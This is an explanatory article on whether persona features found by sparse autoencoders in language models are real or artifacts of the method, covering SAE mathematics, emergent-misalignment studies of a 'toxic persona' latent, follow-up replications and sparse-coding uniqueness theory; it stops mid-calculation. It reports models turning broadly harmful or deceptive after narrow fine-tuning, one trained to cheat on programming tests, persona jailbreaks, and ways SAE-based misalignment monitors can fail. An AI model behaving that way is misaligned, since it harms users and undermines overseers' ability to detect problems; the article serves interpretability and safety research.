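# Are the persona features found by sparse autoencoders unique, or artifacts of the method?

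## Sparse autoencoders, persona features and three meanings of "unique"

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to split that activity into parts a person can recognise. Some parts track a topic or a grammatical form. Others, called persona features, appear to track a character the model can play, such as a villain or a sarcastic adviser. Interest in them grew out of work on emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on narrow bad examples, such as insecure code, starts giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) linked that change in OpenAI's GPT-4o to a handful of persona features, mainly a "toxic persona".

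The features an SAE finds depend on its random starting values, the number of features it is set to learn, and how many can be active at once. A persona feature could therefore be a component of the language model or a by-product of these training choices.

### Activations and superposition

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each one through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model represents a token as a vector of numbers called an activation. This vector has 768 entries in Pythia-160M, a small open model that researchers in this field often use. Single entries are hard to interpret because one entry often responds to several unrelated things. Most researchers instead assume that a concept corresponds to a direction in activation space, and that an activation is roughly a sum of such directions, each scaled by how strongly its concept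 is present.

A space of 768 dimensions has at most 768 mutually perpendicular directions, and a language model plausibly tracks many more concepts than that. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) showed that small artificial networks can represent more concepts than they have dimensions by letting directions overlap, which is called superposition. It was unclear at the time how far this result extended to full-sized models.

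Overlap is tolerable when few concepts are present at once. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which two concepts share one dimension: one adds 1 and the other subtracts 1. Reading positive values as the first concept and negative values as the second fails only when both are present and cancel. If each concept appears independently on 1 token in 100, that happens on 1 token in 10,000. Three concepts can likewise share a plane, with their directions 120 degrees apart. Each is readable alone, but if all three appear at equal strength they sum to zero, and no method can then distinguish "all three" from "none".

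### How an SAE encodes and decodes an activation

An SAE is meant to undo this packing. It learns a long list of directions, called the dictionary, and rebuilds each activation as a sum of a few of them. In an experiment on Pythia-160M in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026), the dictionary had 4,096 directions, of which 40 were active on each token.

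The computation has two steps. Write $x$ for an activation with $d$ entries and $n$ for the dictionary size. The encoder turns $x$ into a code $z$, a list of $n$ strengths, most of them zero. The decoder turns the code back into an approximation $\hat{x}$. In the version that Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, took as their baseline, the two steps are

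$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(x - b_{\mathrm{pre}}) + b_{\mathrm{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,z + b_{\mathrm{pre}}.$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The matrix $W_{\mathrm{enc}}$ has one row per latent, and a latent is one entry of the dictionary. Each row measures how far the activation points in a certain direction. The matching column of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ is the latent's decoder direction, which the decoder adds to the reconstruction in proportion to the latent's strength. The vectors $b_{\mathrm{pre}}$ and $b_{\mathrm{enc}}$ are learned offsets. Training adjusts all these numbers to minimise the loss

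$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1.$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, is a constant $\lambda$, which the trainer picks, times the sum of the latent strengths. It pushes most strengths to zero. Trainers usually fix every decoder direction at length 1. Otherwise, training could lower the penalty just by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the directions to match.

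The L1 penalty has a side effect. What the trainer wants to limit is the number of active latents, known as L0, but the penalty applies to their size. Take a single latent whose correct strength is $a$. The loss is $(a - z)^2 + \lambda z$, and its minimum lies at $z = a - \lambda/2$, so the SAE systematically underestimates the strength of everything it detects. Gao and colleagues avoided this with an older design, the TopK autoencoder, which keeps the $k$ largest values and sets the rest to zero:

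$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(x - b_{\mathrm{pre}})\big), \qquad \mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2.$$

TopK needs no sparsity penalty, because the trainer sets the sparsity level directly by choosing $k$. In their tests, TopK also gave lower reconstruction error than the ReLU design at the same sparsity. Neither loss includes a term for whether the features are meaningful, or for what the language model does with the activation afterwards.

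### Latents and features

A latent is a unit of the SAE, and anyone who has the trained weights can list its decoder direction and the tokens on which it fires. A feature is a structure in the language model itself, which a latent may or may not represent. Many papers, including Wang and colleagues', use the two words interchangeably. Shi and colleagues keep them apart because the method is supposed to establish whether a latent matches one of the model's features. A persona latent is a latent whose strongest examples and steering effects point to a character or speaking role. Steering means adding a multiple of the latent's direction to the model's activations. The persona feature is the structure in the model that the latent represents, if there is one.

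Accurate reconstruction does not show that an SAE has found structure in a model's activations. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide SAE with only one active latent per token could reconstruct every activation perfectly just by spreading its directions densely through the whole space. The number of latents also doesn't measure how many features a model has, because researchers choose that number before training. Shi and colleagues report that only about 12 million of the 34 million latents in one SAE for Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet ever became active.

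The meaning of "feature" also varies. In a discussion of the essay *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, it means a direction in activation space that has a specific function in the model, which is a much stricter definition than a direction along which activations vary.

### Recurrence, uniqueness and use

Someone who calls a persona feature "unique" or "real" may have any of three claims in mind.

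*Recurrence* is the claim that retraining with the same language model, data and settings but a different seed gives a dictionary that contains the same latent direction. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) define the ideal case for a whole dictionary, where two dictionaries $A$ and $A'$ count as equivalent if $A' = APD$. Here $P$ reorders the directions and $D$ rescales them or flips their signs. Nelson and colleagues also require the codes to agree, so that matching latents fire on the same tokens with nearly the same strength.

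In the strict sense, *uniqueness* means that only one sparse decomposition fits the data. For a given sparsity level and permitted error, any two dictionaries that reconstruct the activations within those limits must be the same, as must their codes, apart from reordering and rescaling. Whether this holds depends on the activations and the limits, not on what a particular training run returns. Hopes of listing every feature in a model seem to depend on uniqueness in this sense. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) describes such hopes as presupposing a "unique, objective decomposition" that SAEs can uncover.

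*Use* is the claim that the model computes with the direction, so later layers take it as an input and behave differently when it changes. *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a post written at the safety organisation Apollo Research, distinguishes "features of the activations", which help describe the statistics of the vectors, from "features of the model", which the model uses in its computations.

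### Why recurrence does not establish uniqueness

Suppose a model has one direction, $w_1$, for "a fictional character is speaking" and a perpendicular direction, $w_2$, for "the speaker is a villain". Villains are characters, so $w_2$ appears only with $w_1$, and every activation is either $0$, $w_1$ or $w_1 + w_2$. The labels are invented, but the arithmetic follows Shi and colleagues' construction for any general feature paired with a more specific one.

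Two dictionaries fit these activations perfectly. One contains $w_1$ and $w_2$, and both latents fire on a villain's speech. The other contains $w_1$ and the combined direction $w_1 + w_2$, and only the combined latent fires on a villain's speech, so the "character" latent does not fire even though a character is speaking. This is a case of feature absorption, in which a specific latent fires in place of a general one on some inputs where the general one also applies.

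The L1 penalty breaks the tie. With all directions at length 1, the penalty on a villain token is $2\lambda$ under the first dictionary and $\sqrt{2}\,\lambda$ under the second, so training favours the combined latent whatever the seed. This calculation compares solutions within one family and does not prove that the absorbing one is the best overall. Ten runs might all return the combined latent, but their agreement would come from the penalty they share, since the other dictionary fits the data equally well. A TopK SAE with $k = 2$ has no penalty to break the tie, so different seeds could learn different dictionaries.

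Two SAEs with the same dictionary can still encode an activation differently. For example, a dictionary in the plane might contain the directions $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$, and the two diagonals $(1,1)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(1,-1)/\sqrt{2}$. The activation $(3,1)$ is 3 times the first direction plus 1 times the second. It is also $2\sqrt{2}$ times the first diagonal plus $\sqrt{2}$ times the other. Both codes are exact and use two latents, but they have no latent in common. If $(1,0)$ were a persona latent, it would be active on this token in an SAE that used the first code and inactive in one that used the second. Nelson and colleagues proved a general version: for some dictionaries, any accurate encoder has an equally accurate alternative that activates different latents on a non-negligible share of inputs.

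Separate SAE runs could also give different results even if a single best decomposition exists. An SAE's loss has many local optima, solutions that no small adjustment improves, and Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences they saw between seeds to these optima. A persona latent that fails to recur across runs is poor evidence of a persona feature, but it does not show that the model lacks one.

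### Why uniqueness does not establish use

The Apollo Research post gives a simple example. A model's activations represent four objects: a blue square, a red square, a blue circle and a red circle. Later layers use colour and shape separately, so the model's own features are blue, red, square and circle. An SAE with four latents can describe each object with one active latent if each latent stands for a whole object, but it needs two if the latents stand for colours and shapes. Training favours the sparser description, so the SAE learns the four whole objects instead of the model's own features.

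With the offsets set to zero and one active latent allowed per token, the whole-object dictionary is the only one with four latents that fits exactly, so every run that found the optimum would return it. The dictionary is unique and recurs across runs, but the model's later computation still has no "blue square" variable. According to the post, adjusting the sparsity penalty would probably not help, because the activations alone are not enough to determine which description the later layers use.

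SAEs seem likely to make this error with personas. If a model represented "villain" and "sarcastic" separately, an SAE might well learn combined features such as "sarcastic villain" and "earnest villain", each with convincing examples. This is an inference from a toy case, and the post contains no experiment on persona latents.

A direction can also carry information that the model doesn't use. Shi and colleagues cite a proof that in suitable random, untrained layers, a simple linear formula can read out "A and B" for every pair of input features A and B, even though no training has given those combinations a purpose. Being able to read a persona from an activation therefore doesn't show that the persona drives the output.

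Evidence that a model uses a latent requires interventions. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) ablated latents in Claude 3 Sonnet, setting a latent to zero at one token and measuring how the model's next-token prediction changed. But *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* showed that changing activations within a chosen set of directions can produce exactly the intended behaviour and still mislead about how the model normally produces it.

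### What "artifact" means, and who needs to know

The meaning of "artifact" depends on which claim is disputed. If the claim is recurrence, calling a persona latent an artifact means that it depends on the seed, and another run would not have contained it. If the claim is uniqueness, it means that the latent depends on the settings, because other decompositions fit equally well and the penalty, dictionary size or sparsity level selected this one. If the claim is use, it means that the latent results from describing activations in isolation. The pattern exists in the activations and may appear in every run, but the model does not compute with it. Showing that a persona latent is not an artifact in one of these senses does not rule out the others.

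How much this matters depends on how the SAE is used. A monitor that applies one fixed SAE to one model can rely on a latent that predicts bad behaviour, whether or not that latent is unique. Wang and colleagues found that their toxic persona latent separated misaligned models from aligned ones, sometimes before their tests of the models' answers showed a problem, and they proposed this kind of check as an early warning. But if engineers retrain the SAE, say after updating the model, the same latent has to appear again, or the monitor's old threshold and label may no longer correspond to anything. Absorption is a danger that is harder to notice, since a general "villain" latent could fail to activate on the villains for which the SAE has a more specific latent. An auditor who wants to certify that a model has no deceptive persona needs more than a latent that recurs, because Paulo and Belrose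 found interpretable latents in one run that were missing from another.

Editing a model through a persona latent depends on whether the model uses that latent's direction. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, steered individual persona latents in open-weight models and could induce misalignment and largely reverse it. This is direct evidence that the directions of persona latents can affect behaviour, but it does not show whether each direction is one of the model's own variables or a blend of several. If a model tracks sarcasm and villainy separately, subtracting a "sarcastic villain" latent may leave the earnest villain untouched and remove some harmless sarcasm. Song and colleagues also warn that where latents vary strongly between runs, the results of steering and ablation can themselves be artifacts of the seed.

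## How persona features are found and what the search shows

Wang and colleagues found the toxic persona latent while investigating why GPT-4o became broadly malicious after training on bad examples from a narrow domain. They searched one SAE for latents that became more active after this training and could reproduce the malicious behaviour. Most later studies of misaligned personas adapt their procedure.

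### The models and the SAE

Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o write questions in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, with correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong answers. They added datasets of secure and insecure code, then fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on each dataset, usually with 6,000 examples. They gave every copy the same 44 prompts, such as a request for ten quick ways to make money. A GPT-4o grader counted an answer as misaligned if it showed intent to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts, as a copy trained on bad car advice did when it suggested robbing a bank.

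Wang and colleagues trained the SAE on GPT-4o's base model, the version that has not yet been trained to be a chat assistant. They used activations from the middle layer on 136 billion tokens of pre-training text. The dictionary had 2.1 million latents, and a TopK rule kept 64 active per token. They then applied this SAE to the chat model before and after fine-tuning, assuming that a dictionary learned from one model still describes closely related models. They cite earlier evidence that base-model SAEs transfer well, but warn that longer fine-tuning might need other tools.

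The dictionary existed before the fine-tuning, so a persona latent in it cannot be a product of the bad advice. But Vetter and colleagues point out that comparing models with a dictionary made beforehand can show which existing latents become more or less active, but cannot reveal a feature that forms during fine-tuning.

### From 2.1 million latents to ten

The search began with a ranking. For each latent $i$, Wang and colleagues averaged the activation strength over the tokens of the 44 prompts, leaving out the system message, and computed

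$$\Delta_i = \bar z_i^{\,\text{after}} - \bar z_i^{\,\text{before}}.$$

They averaged this difference over nine misaligned models, eight trained on obviously wrong advice and one on insecure code, and ranked the latents by the result. Each latent's number is its rank, so latent #10 had the tenth-largest average rise. They kept the top 1,000, about one latent in 2,000, for the next stage.

A latent can become more active after fine-tuning without affecting the model's answers, so Wang and colleagues steered the original GPT-4o with each of the 1,000 candidates, at every token and with a strength of 0.4 times the typical activation length. They kept the 40 that produced the most misalignment and tried 15 strengths for each, from 0.05 to 0.75. They then narrowed these to ten, judging each latent at the highest strength that left no more than 10% of answers incoherent. Steering the misaligned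 models in the opposite direction with these ten latents reduced the models' misalignment.

They interpreted the ten latents only after that. With help from OpenAI's o3 model, they read the web texts and chat logs that activated each latent most, and they listed the vocabulary tokens whose output directions lay closest to the latent's decoder direction. They named #10 "toxic persona" and grouped three others as sarcastic personas: #89 (sarcastic advice), #31 (sarcasm and satire) and #55 (sarcasm in fiction). The remaining six include latents for understatement, scathing reviews and first-person narrative, which are closer to writing styles than to characters. The decoder directions of the sarcasm latents are much more similar to one another than random pairs are, so these latents could be pieces of one split feature.

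### The evidence for latent #10

In web text, latent #10 fires most strongly on quotations from morally dubious people, such as wartime airmen joking about the targets they had shot at. In chat logs, it fires on offensive passages and on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. Its nearest vocabulary tokens include "killing", "attackers" and "executions", but also "/car" and "allot". When Wang and colleagues steered GPT-4o with it, the model answered like a comically evil character and recommended more illegal acts, but its factual errors did not increase, whereas steering with latent #31 did produce factual errors.

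These observations would also fit a latent for nasty language in general. To test the persona reading, Wang and colleagues took 15,000 jailbreak prompts from the internet and had OpenAI's o3-mini pick out those that tell the model to adopt a transgressive character. They scored each prompt by the latent's peak activation and calculated the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen persona jailbreak scores higher than a randomly chosen prompt of another kind. It was 0.96 against benign prompts and 0.93 against other jailbreaks. The second figure is more informative because any jailbreak detector could do well on the first. Wang and colleagues gave AUROCs only for #10, so it's unclear how many other latents would do as well.

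The proposal to use latent #10 as an early warning is based on how its activation changes with fine-tuning. In the domains Wang and colleagues examined, the increase in activation separated misaligned from aligned models without error, and the average activation on a single evaluation prompt was enough to tell them apart accurately. When they mixed good and bad training data, activation rose substantially with only 5% bad examples, while the misalignment score was still zero. Misalignment appeared at 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for code. Activation also rose in a GPT-4o model trained to cheat on programming tests. That model scored zero for misalignment on the main evaluation but was more deceptive on others.

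However, #10 was barely active in some models fine-tuned on human-written data, even though the grader marked some of their answers as misaligned. These answers were often close to incoherent, and Wang and colleagues think they reflect a different phenomenon from emergent misalignment. If so, #10 detects one cause of bad answers, and a low reading doesn't rule out others.

Wang and colleagues also steered the original GPT-4o with latent #10, before any fine-tuning, and measured how well it predicted the training answers. Its predictions improved on all the datasets of incorrect advice and worsened on almost all the datasets of correct advice. Steering with this latent therefore helps the model fit bad advice without any change to its weights, which helps explain why fine-tuning on such advice raises the latent.

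### Where selection enters

Wang and colleagues used the same 44 prompts to rank the latents, to choose the strongest by steering and to report the steering effects. Picking the best ten of 1,000 noisy measurements tends to overstate how strong those ten are. The separation of aligned from misaligned models also partly results from how the latents were selected, since the ranking favoured latents that had risen in nine of the misaligned models. The jailbreak test, the cheating model and the mixtures with little bad data are better evidence because they were not used to choose latent #10.

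The ranking also required an evaluation that had already exposed the problem. Wang and colleagues therefore ranked the latents again using only 100 examples from each fine-tuning dataset. Latent #10 came 58th and the three sarcastic personas came between 45th and 73rd, so an auditor who read through the top 100 would have found all four. Two of the other six fell outside the top 1,000. The four persona latents thus rank highly even without the evaluation prompts, although the steering stage still used those prompts.

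None of these checks varies the SAE. The October 2025 version of the paper reports only one. Wang and colleagues did train several models with three random seeds each, but those seeds were for fine-tuning GPT-4o. They also found the top latents so consistent across models that a single misaligned model was enough to find them, but they used the same SAE for every model. Another SAE might split the toxic persona into two latents or include it in a broader one, and the search would still return ten top latents.

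Some evidence indicates that a direction controlling misalignment can exist independently of any SAE dictionary. Wang and colleagues describe work by Soligo and colleagues (2025), who used no SAE. They subtracted a model's average activation on aligned answers from its average on misaligned ones, and steering with the resulting direction also produced misalignment.

### Helpful latents and a different ranking

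In December 2025, OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* examined the other end of the list, the 1,000 latents whose activations fell most after training on bad advice. It used the same procedure and the same 2-million-latent SAE. It also mentions an appendix update to Wang and colleagues' paper that contains an early version of these experiments.

The latent whose activation fell most, #-1, was also the best at reversing misalignment. Steering with it brought both misalignment and incoherence below 1% in every misaligned model. In conversations it fires most strongly on the marker that opens the assistant's turn, and it is the most active latent in the dictionary on that marker. For these and similar reasons, OpenAI calls it the "assistant persona". Many of the latents that were best at reversing misalignment had only a limited ability to make the original model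 misbehave when steered negatively, whereas the toxic and sarcastic latents can both cause misalignment and reverse it.

The labels of the other repairing latents are less suggestive of a character, and include grief-filled news, quotations in official announcements and legal or financial documents. The list loosely fits a helpful assistant, since several labels concern answers and advice, but treating a collection of writing styles as a persona is an interpretation.

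A second follow-up changed the ranking rule. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, point out that the latents that rise most need not cause the behaviour, so a shortlist based on rises can leave out the most important ones. They ranked latents by an estimate of causal effect instead. Let $L$ be the loss on a given answer, which is lower when the model finds the answer more probable. Let $a_t$ be the activation at token $t$, $\bar a$ the average activation over many prompts, $g_t$ the gradient of $L$ with respect to $a_t$, and $d_i$ the latent's decoder direction. If one resets the activation's component along $d_i$ to its average value, the loss changes by approximately

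$$\delta_{i,t} = -(g_t \cdot d_i)\,\big((a_t - \bar a)\cdot d_i\big).$$

Suppose the activation is 3 units above average along $d_i$, and each extra unit lowers the loss by 0.2. The score is then 0.6, meaning that removing that component would make the answer less probable. The formula is only an approximation, but it needs just one gradient calculation for all the latents, whereas exact measurement needs a separate run for each. The only part of the SAE that the formula uses is the decoder direction, so two SAEs that contained the same direction would give it the same score even if they activated different latents on the token.

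Dupre la Tour and Mossing applied this method to a model trained on inaccurate health information, comparing 35 pairs of misaligned and aligned answers to the same prompts. They repeated it with 148 pairs from a model that sometimes endorsed users' beliefs when it should not have. In both cases, the 100 latents ranked highest by attribution included more that could steer the behaviour than the 100 ranked highest by increase in activation.

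The same latent ranked first both times. It was also the strongest for steering, increasing misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%. Its strongest examples are long, heated political arguments, and Dupre la Tour and Mossing call it "provocative". They do not relate it to latent #10, whose examples and nearest tokens are different. They say only that they typically use an SAE with 2 million latents, so this may or may not be Wang and colleagues' dictionary. Either way, the strongest latent they found for emergent misalignment looks more like a rhetorical style than a character. The prominence of personas in the first study may be partly due to its ranking rule.

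### The search in open-weight models

In *Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models*, Arditi and Chen (2025) partly reproduced the result on two smaller models with public weights, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They trained SAEs with 131,072 latents on these chat models, using pre-training text, chat logs and about 0.5% misalignment data. After fine-tuning each model on bad medical advice, they measured the average change in activation at the last token before the answer and selected the 200 latents whose decoder directions were closest to that change.

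From these 200 latents, the researchers chose ten per model by hand, using labels from Anthropic's Claude and steering tests on 32 multiple-choice questions. The Llama list includes a latent that fires on prompts asking the model to play an evil, unrestricted character. The Qwen list includes one for fictional villains and one for sarcasm. Removing all ten from a model at one layer reduced misaligned answers significantly but did not eliminate them. To the researchers' surprise, training on good medical advice also strengthened many of these latents, though usually less.

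The ten Llama latents overlapped only slightly with the change. The closest had a cosine similarity of 0.134 with it, which accounts for less than 2% of the change's squared length. For comparison, the best match among 131,072 random directions in Llama's 4,096 dimensions would be about 0.07. This comparison is rough because activations are not spread evenly in all directions, but it suggests that the persona latents are a real but small part of the change.

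To test whether a different fine-tuning run would give different latents, the researchers repeated the fine-tuning with three seeds, using the same SAE throughout. In Llama, 145 of the top 200 latents appeared in all three runs, including all ten of the chosen ones. In Qwen, 158 of the top 200 did, including five of the chosen ten.

Vetter and colleagues followed Wang and colleagues' method more closely and added two Gemma models. They picked 126 candidates from the most shifted latents, mainly by label, and 25 of them induced coherent misalignment when steered. The strongest, a "harmful jailbreak persona" in Gemma 3 27B, produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, against at most 35% after fine-tuning on bad data. Qwen's strongest reached only 16%, below the 25% they list for fine-tuning. A larger rise in activation did not predict a larger steering effect.

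As a control for the choice of latents, they also steered three of the models with 50 latents drawn at random from the same shortlists. At the best coherent strength, these gave average misalignment rates of 0.06% to 0.20%, compared with 2.2% to 4.6% for the hand-picked latents. An interpretable label therefore helps predict what a latent will do, even though most of the labelled candidates failed.

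Three of the four effective Llama latents, and one of the Qwen latents, had already appeared on Arditi and Chen's lists. Because the two teams ranked latents differently, this overlap is independent confirmation of the selection method. It doesn't test whether other dictionaries would contain the same latents, because Vetter and colleagues used the SAEs that Arditi and Chen had released. *Understanding Emergent Misalignment via Feature Superposition Geometry* (2026) reports that in Gemma-2, Llama-3.1 and gpt-oss models, latents tied to misalignment-inducing data lie closer to latents for harmful behaviour than latents from harmless data do.

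### Assistant, roleplay and story personas

Other studies start from characters the user requests. *Many Are My Names* (Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared three settings in Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small chat model from Google. The model answered as its usual assistant self, as one of four assigned characters (a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot and a dog), or as the writer of a story. The team collected 42,500 samples and used public SAEs with about 65,000 latents at layers 9, 17 and 22.

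Between 11,755 and 31,357 latents per layer were active at the positions they studied, which were the words "you" and "I" and the boundary between turns. They kept a latent only if it fired often, distinguished between the settings and had a consistent effect when steered. At the turn boundary, it also had to survive rewording of the prompt. This left 108, 225 and 196 latents at the three layers. SAEs often split one feature among several latents, and they set the main frequency threshold at 40% of samples by assuming an average of 2.5 latents per feature, each firing on about $1/2.5$ of the relevant samples. They did not measure splitting for this SAE, and they note that other thresholds or SAE configurations could change the counts.

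Latents for the assistant's traits and identity stayed active when the model played a character but were almost absent from stories. One that makes the model validate the user's feelings fired in at least 99.5% of samples for the assistant and for all four characters, a janitor, a robot, a dog and a teacher. Latent 133 at layer 9, which makes the writing more immersive and theatrical, fired in 4.3% of assistant samples and in at least 97.5% for the janitor, robot and dog, but in only 45% for the teacher, the character most like the assistant. Danilov and colleagues conclude that roleplay adds a character on top of the assistant rather than replacing it.

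A consistent steering effect proves little on its own. In a control experiment with 50 random directions per layer, 72%, 60% and 40% of them passed the same steering test at the three layers. But none of the random directions brought out the assistant's traits or identity. The case for the assistant latents therefore rests on the particular effect they produce and on when they fire.

Repeating the study on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with separately trained SAEs gave the same overall pattern. One Llama latent fired in none of the assistant samples and in at least 99.8% of the roleplay samples. The replication makes it less likely that the division between assistant and roleplay is an artifact of one dictionary. It can't show that any particular latent recurs, because the two models have different activation spaces and the team matched latents by what they do.

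Murugan, in *Persona Subgraphs*, compared eight personas in Gemma-2-2B and found a sharper division between them. Any two shared 21.3% of their latents on average, and each had between 620 and 1,369 "signature" latents of its own, concentrated in layers 21 to 24. The percentage is a Jaccard similarity, the number of shared latents divided by the number that either persona uses, and it depends on how finely the dictionary splits features. Suppose two personas share 30 latents and have 35 each of their own, for a similarity of 30%. If a finer dictionary replaced ten of the shared latents with separate versions for each persona, the similarity would drop to 20 out of 110, or 18%, with no change in the model. This is a reason not to read such percentages as properties of the model alone.

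*Mechanistic Personality Analysis of LLMs* (2026) applies a similar search to personality traits. It uses one ready-made SAE at layer 19 of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and ranks the SAE's latents by how much their activation differs between texts that express a trait and texts that don't.

### How many dictionaries each study compared

Almost none of this work compares two SAEs trained on activations from the same layer of the same model, which is necessary to test whether a feature recurs.

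| Study | Model and main layers | Latents (active per token) | Second SAE on the same activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | GPT-4o, middle | 2.1 million (64) | None reported |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o, middle | Same SAE | None reported |
| Dupre la Tour and Mossing | Not named, middle | Typically 2 million | None reported |
| Arditi and Chen | Llama-3.1-8B, 11; Qwen2.5-7B, 15 | 131,072 (64) | Three more at Llama layer 11 |
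| Vetter and colleagues | Same two models and layers; Gemma 2 9B, 20; Gemma 3 27B, 31 | 131,000 (64 or about 100); 262,000 (50) for Gemma 3 | None reported |
| Danilov and colleagues | Gemma-3-4B, 9, 17, 22; Llama-3.1-8B, 7, 15, 23 | 65,000; 131,072 | None reported |

In a short experiment, Arditi and Chen varied the text used to train the SAE. Alongside their main SAE for layer 11 of Llama, they trained one without the misalignment data, one on chat logs alone and one on pre-training text alone. The SAE trained only on pre-training text had substantially fewer latents relevant to misalignment than those whose training included chat. They call the result preliminary. It is also in some tension with Wang and colleagues' success with pre-training text alone, although Wang and colleagues' SAE had a dictionary 16 times larger and over 200 times as much training data.

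If the result holds, the choice of training text helps determine whether a persona latent appears at all. But Arditi and Chen compared whole distributions of similarity scores and steering effects, and did not check whether a given latent, such as the one for evil characters, had a counterpart in the other three dictionaries.

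## The conditions under which a sparse decomposition is unique

Even when a persona study has no second dictionary for comparison, mathematics could give a reason to expect that one would agree with the first. Signal processing researchers worked out when a sparse decomposition is unique, mostly with images and sounds in mind. Their theorems cover vectors in general and don't specifically address persona latents, so the persona labels in the examples below are illustrations, and any conclusions about personas are inferences.

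When the dictionary is known, the question is only whether an activation has a single sparse code. The problem is harder for SAEs because both the dictionary and the codes are unknown.

### Spark and the uniqueness of codes

The dictionary is a matrix $A$ with $d$ rows and $n$ columns, where each column is a direction of length 1. An activation with code $z$ is then $x = Az$. When $n$ is larger than $d$, this system has more unknowns than equations, so infinitely many codes reproduce $x$ exactly. Allowing at most $k$ active latents can leave only one code that reproduces $x$.

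Whether it does depends on a number called the spark. Bruckstein, Donoho and Elad (2009), in *From Sparse Solutions of Systems of Equations to Sparse Modeling of Signals*, define it as the smallest number of columns that are linearly dependent, meaning that some weighted sum of them, with weights that are not all zero, equals the zero vector. If the spark is greater than $2k$, no activation has two different codes with $k$ or fewer active latents. The proof takes two lines. Suppose $z$ and $z'$ are both such codes for the same activation. Then

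$$A(z - z') = Az - Az' = 0, \qquad \lVert z - z' \rVert_0 \le 2k,$$

where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_0$ counts the nonzero entries. If the codes differed, at most $2k$ columns would be linearly dependent, which a spark above $2k$ rules out.

The converse also holds if strengths may be negative. If a set of $2k$ or fewer columns is dependent, some weighted sum of them equals zero, and moving half of its terms to the other side of the equation gives two codes for the same vector. SAE strengths are usually nonnegative, which excludes some of these rival codes, so an SAE dictionary could have unique codes even if its spark is too low for the theorem to apply.

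The four directions in the plane from the earlier example have spark 3, because no two are parallel and any three vectors in a plane are linearly dependent. Codes with one active latent are therefore unique, since 3 is greater than 2, but codes with two are not, since 3 is not greater than 4. That is why the activation $(3,1)$ had two exact codes with no latent in common.

One small set of linearly dependent columns can severely limit the guarantee for the whole dictionary. Suppose a dictionary of many thousands of latents includes "villain", "sarcastic" and a third direction proportional to their sum, "sarcastic villain". Those three are linearly dependent, so the spark is at most 3 and the theorem guarantees uniqueness only for $k = 1$, however well separated all the other latents are.

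The largest possible spark is $d + 1$, because any $d + 1$ vectors in $d$ dimensions are linearly dependent. A matrix of independent random Gaussian numbers reaches this maximum with probability 1. For a particular dictionary, though, finding the spark means searching through sets of columns, and the number of sets grows rapidly with their size.

### Coherence and restricted isometry

Mutual coherence is much easier to compute. It is the largest absolute cosine similarity between any two columns:

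$$\mu = \max_{i \neq j} |a_i \cdot a_j|.$$

A low coherence forces the spark to be high. Suppose $p$ columns are dependent, so that $\sum_i c_i a_i = 0$, and let $c_1$ be the largest weight in absolute value. Taking the inner product with $a_1$ gives $c_1 = -\sum_{i \ge 2} c_i\,(a_i \cdot a_1)$. Each of the $p - 1$ terms on the right is at most $\mu|c_1|$ in size, so $1 \le (p-1)\mu$ and $p \ge 1 + 1/\mu$. The spark is therefore at least $1 + 1/\mu$, and a code is unique whenever

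$$k < \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 + \tfrac{1}{\mu}\right).$$

Bruckstein and colleagues prove that, under the same condition, two practical methods always find the sparsest code. The first greedily picks one direction at a time, and the second minimises the sum of the strengths instead of the number of nonzero strengths. Without such a condition, finding the sparsest code is NP-hard, so no known efficient method works in every case.

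Neither spark nor uniqueness of exact codes takes account of error, and SAEs reconstruct activations only approximately. The restricted isometry property deals with this. In the form that Nelson and colleagues use, a dictionary has the property at level $\delta$ if

$$(1 - \delta)\lVert z \rVert^2 \le \lVert Az \rVert^2 \le (1 + \delta)\lVert z \rVert^2$$

for every sufficiently sparse $z$. In other words, every small set of columns behaves almost as if its members were perpendicular. If the inequality holds with $\delta < 1$ for all codes with up to $2k$ active latents, no such code can give the zero vector, so the spark is above $2k$.

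The restricted isometry property also limits how far apart two codes can be when reconstruction is imperfect. Suppose two codes with $k$ active latents each reconstruct an activation to within $\varepsilon$. Their reconstructions differ by at most $2\varepsilon$, so the codes differ by at most $2\varepsilon/\sqrt{1-\delta}$. This is $2.8\,\varepsilon$ at $\delta = 0.5$ and $20\,\varepsilon$ at $\delta = 0.99$. Checking the property has the same drawback as computing the spark, since it involves every combination of latents.

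### A dictionary of realistic size

Take activations with 768 entries, a dictionary of 16,384 latents and 64 active latents per token. So many directions can't all be nearly perpendicular in so few dimensions. A result known as the Welch bound sets a floor on the coherence:

$$\mu \ge \sqrt{\frac{n - d}{d\,(n-1)}} = \sqrt{\frac{15{,}616}{768 \times 16{,}383}} \approx 0.035.$$

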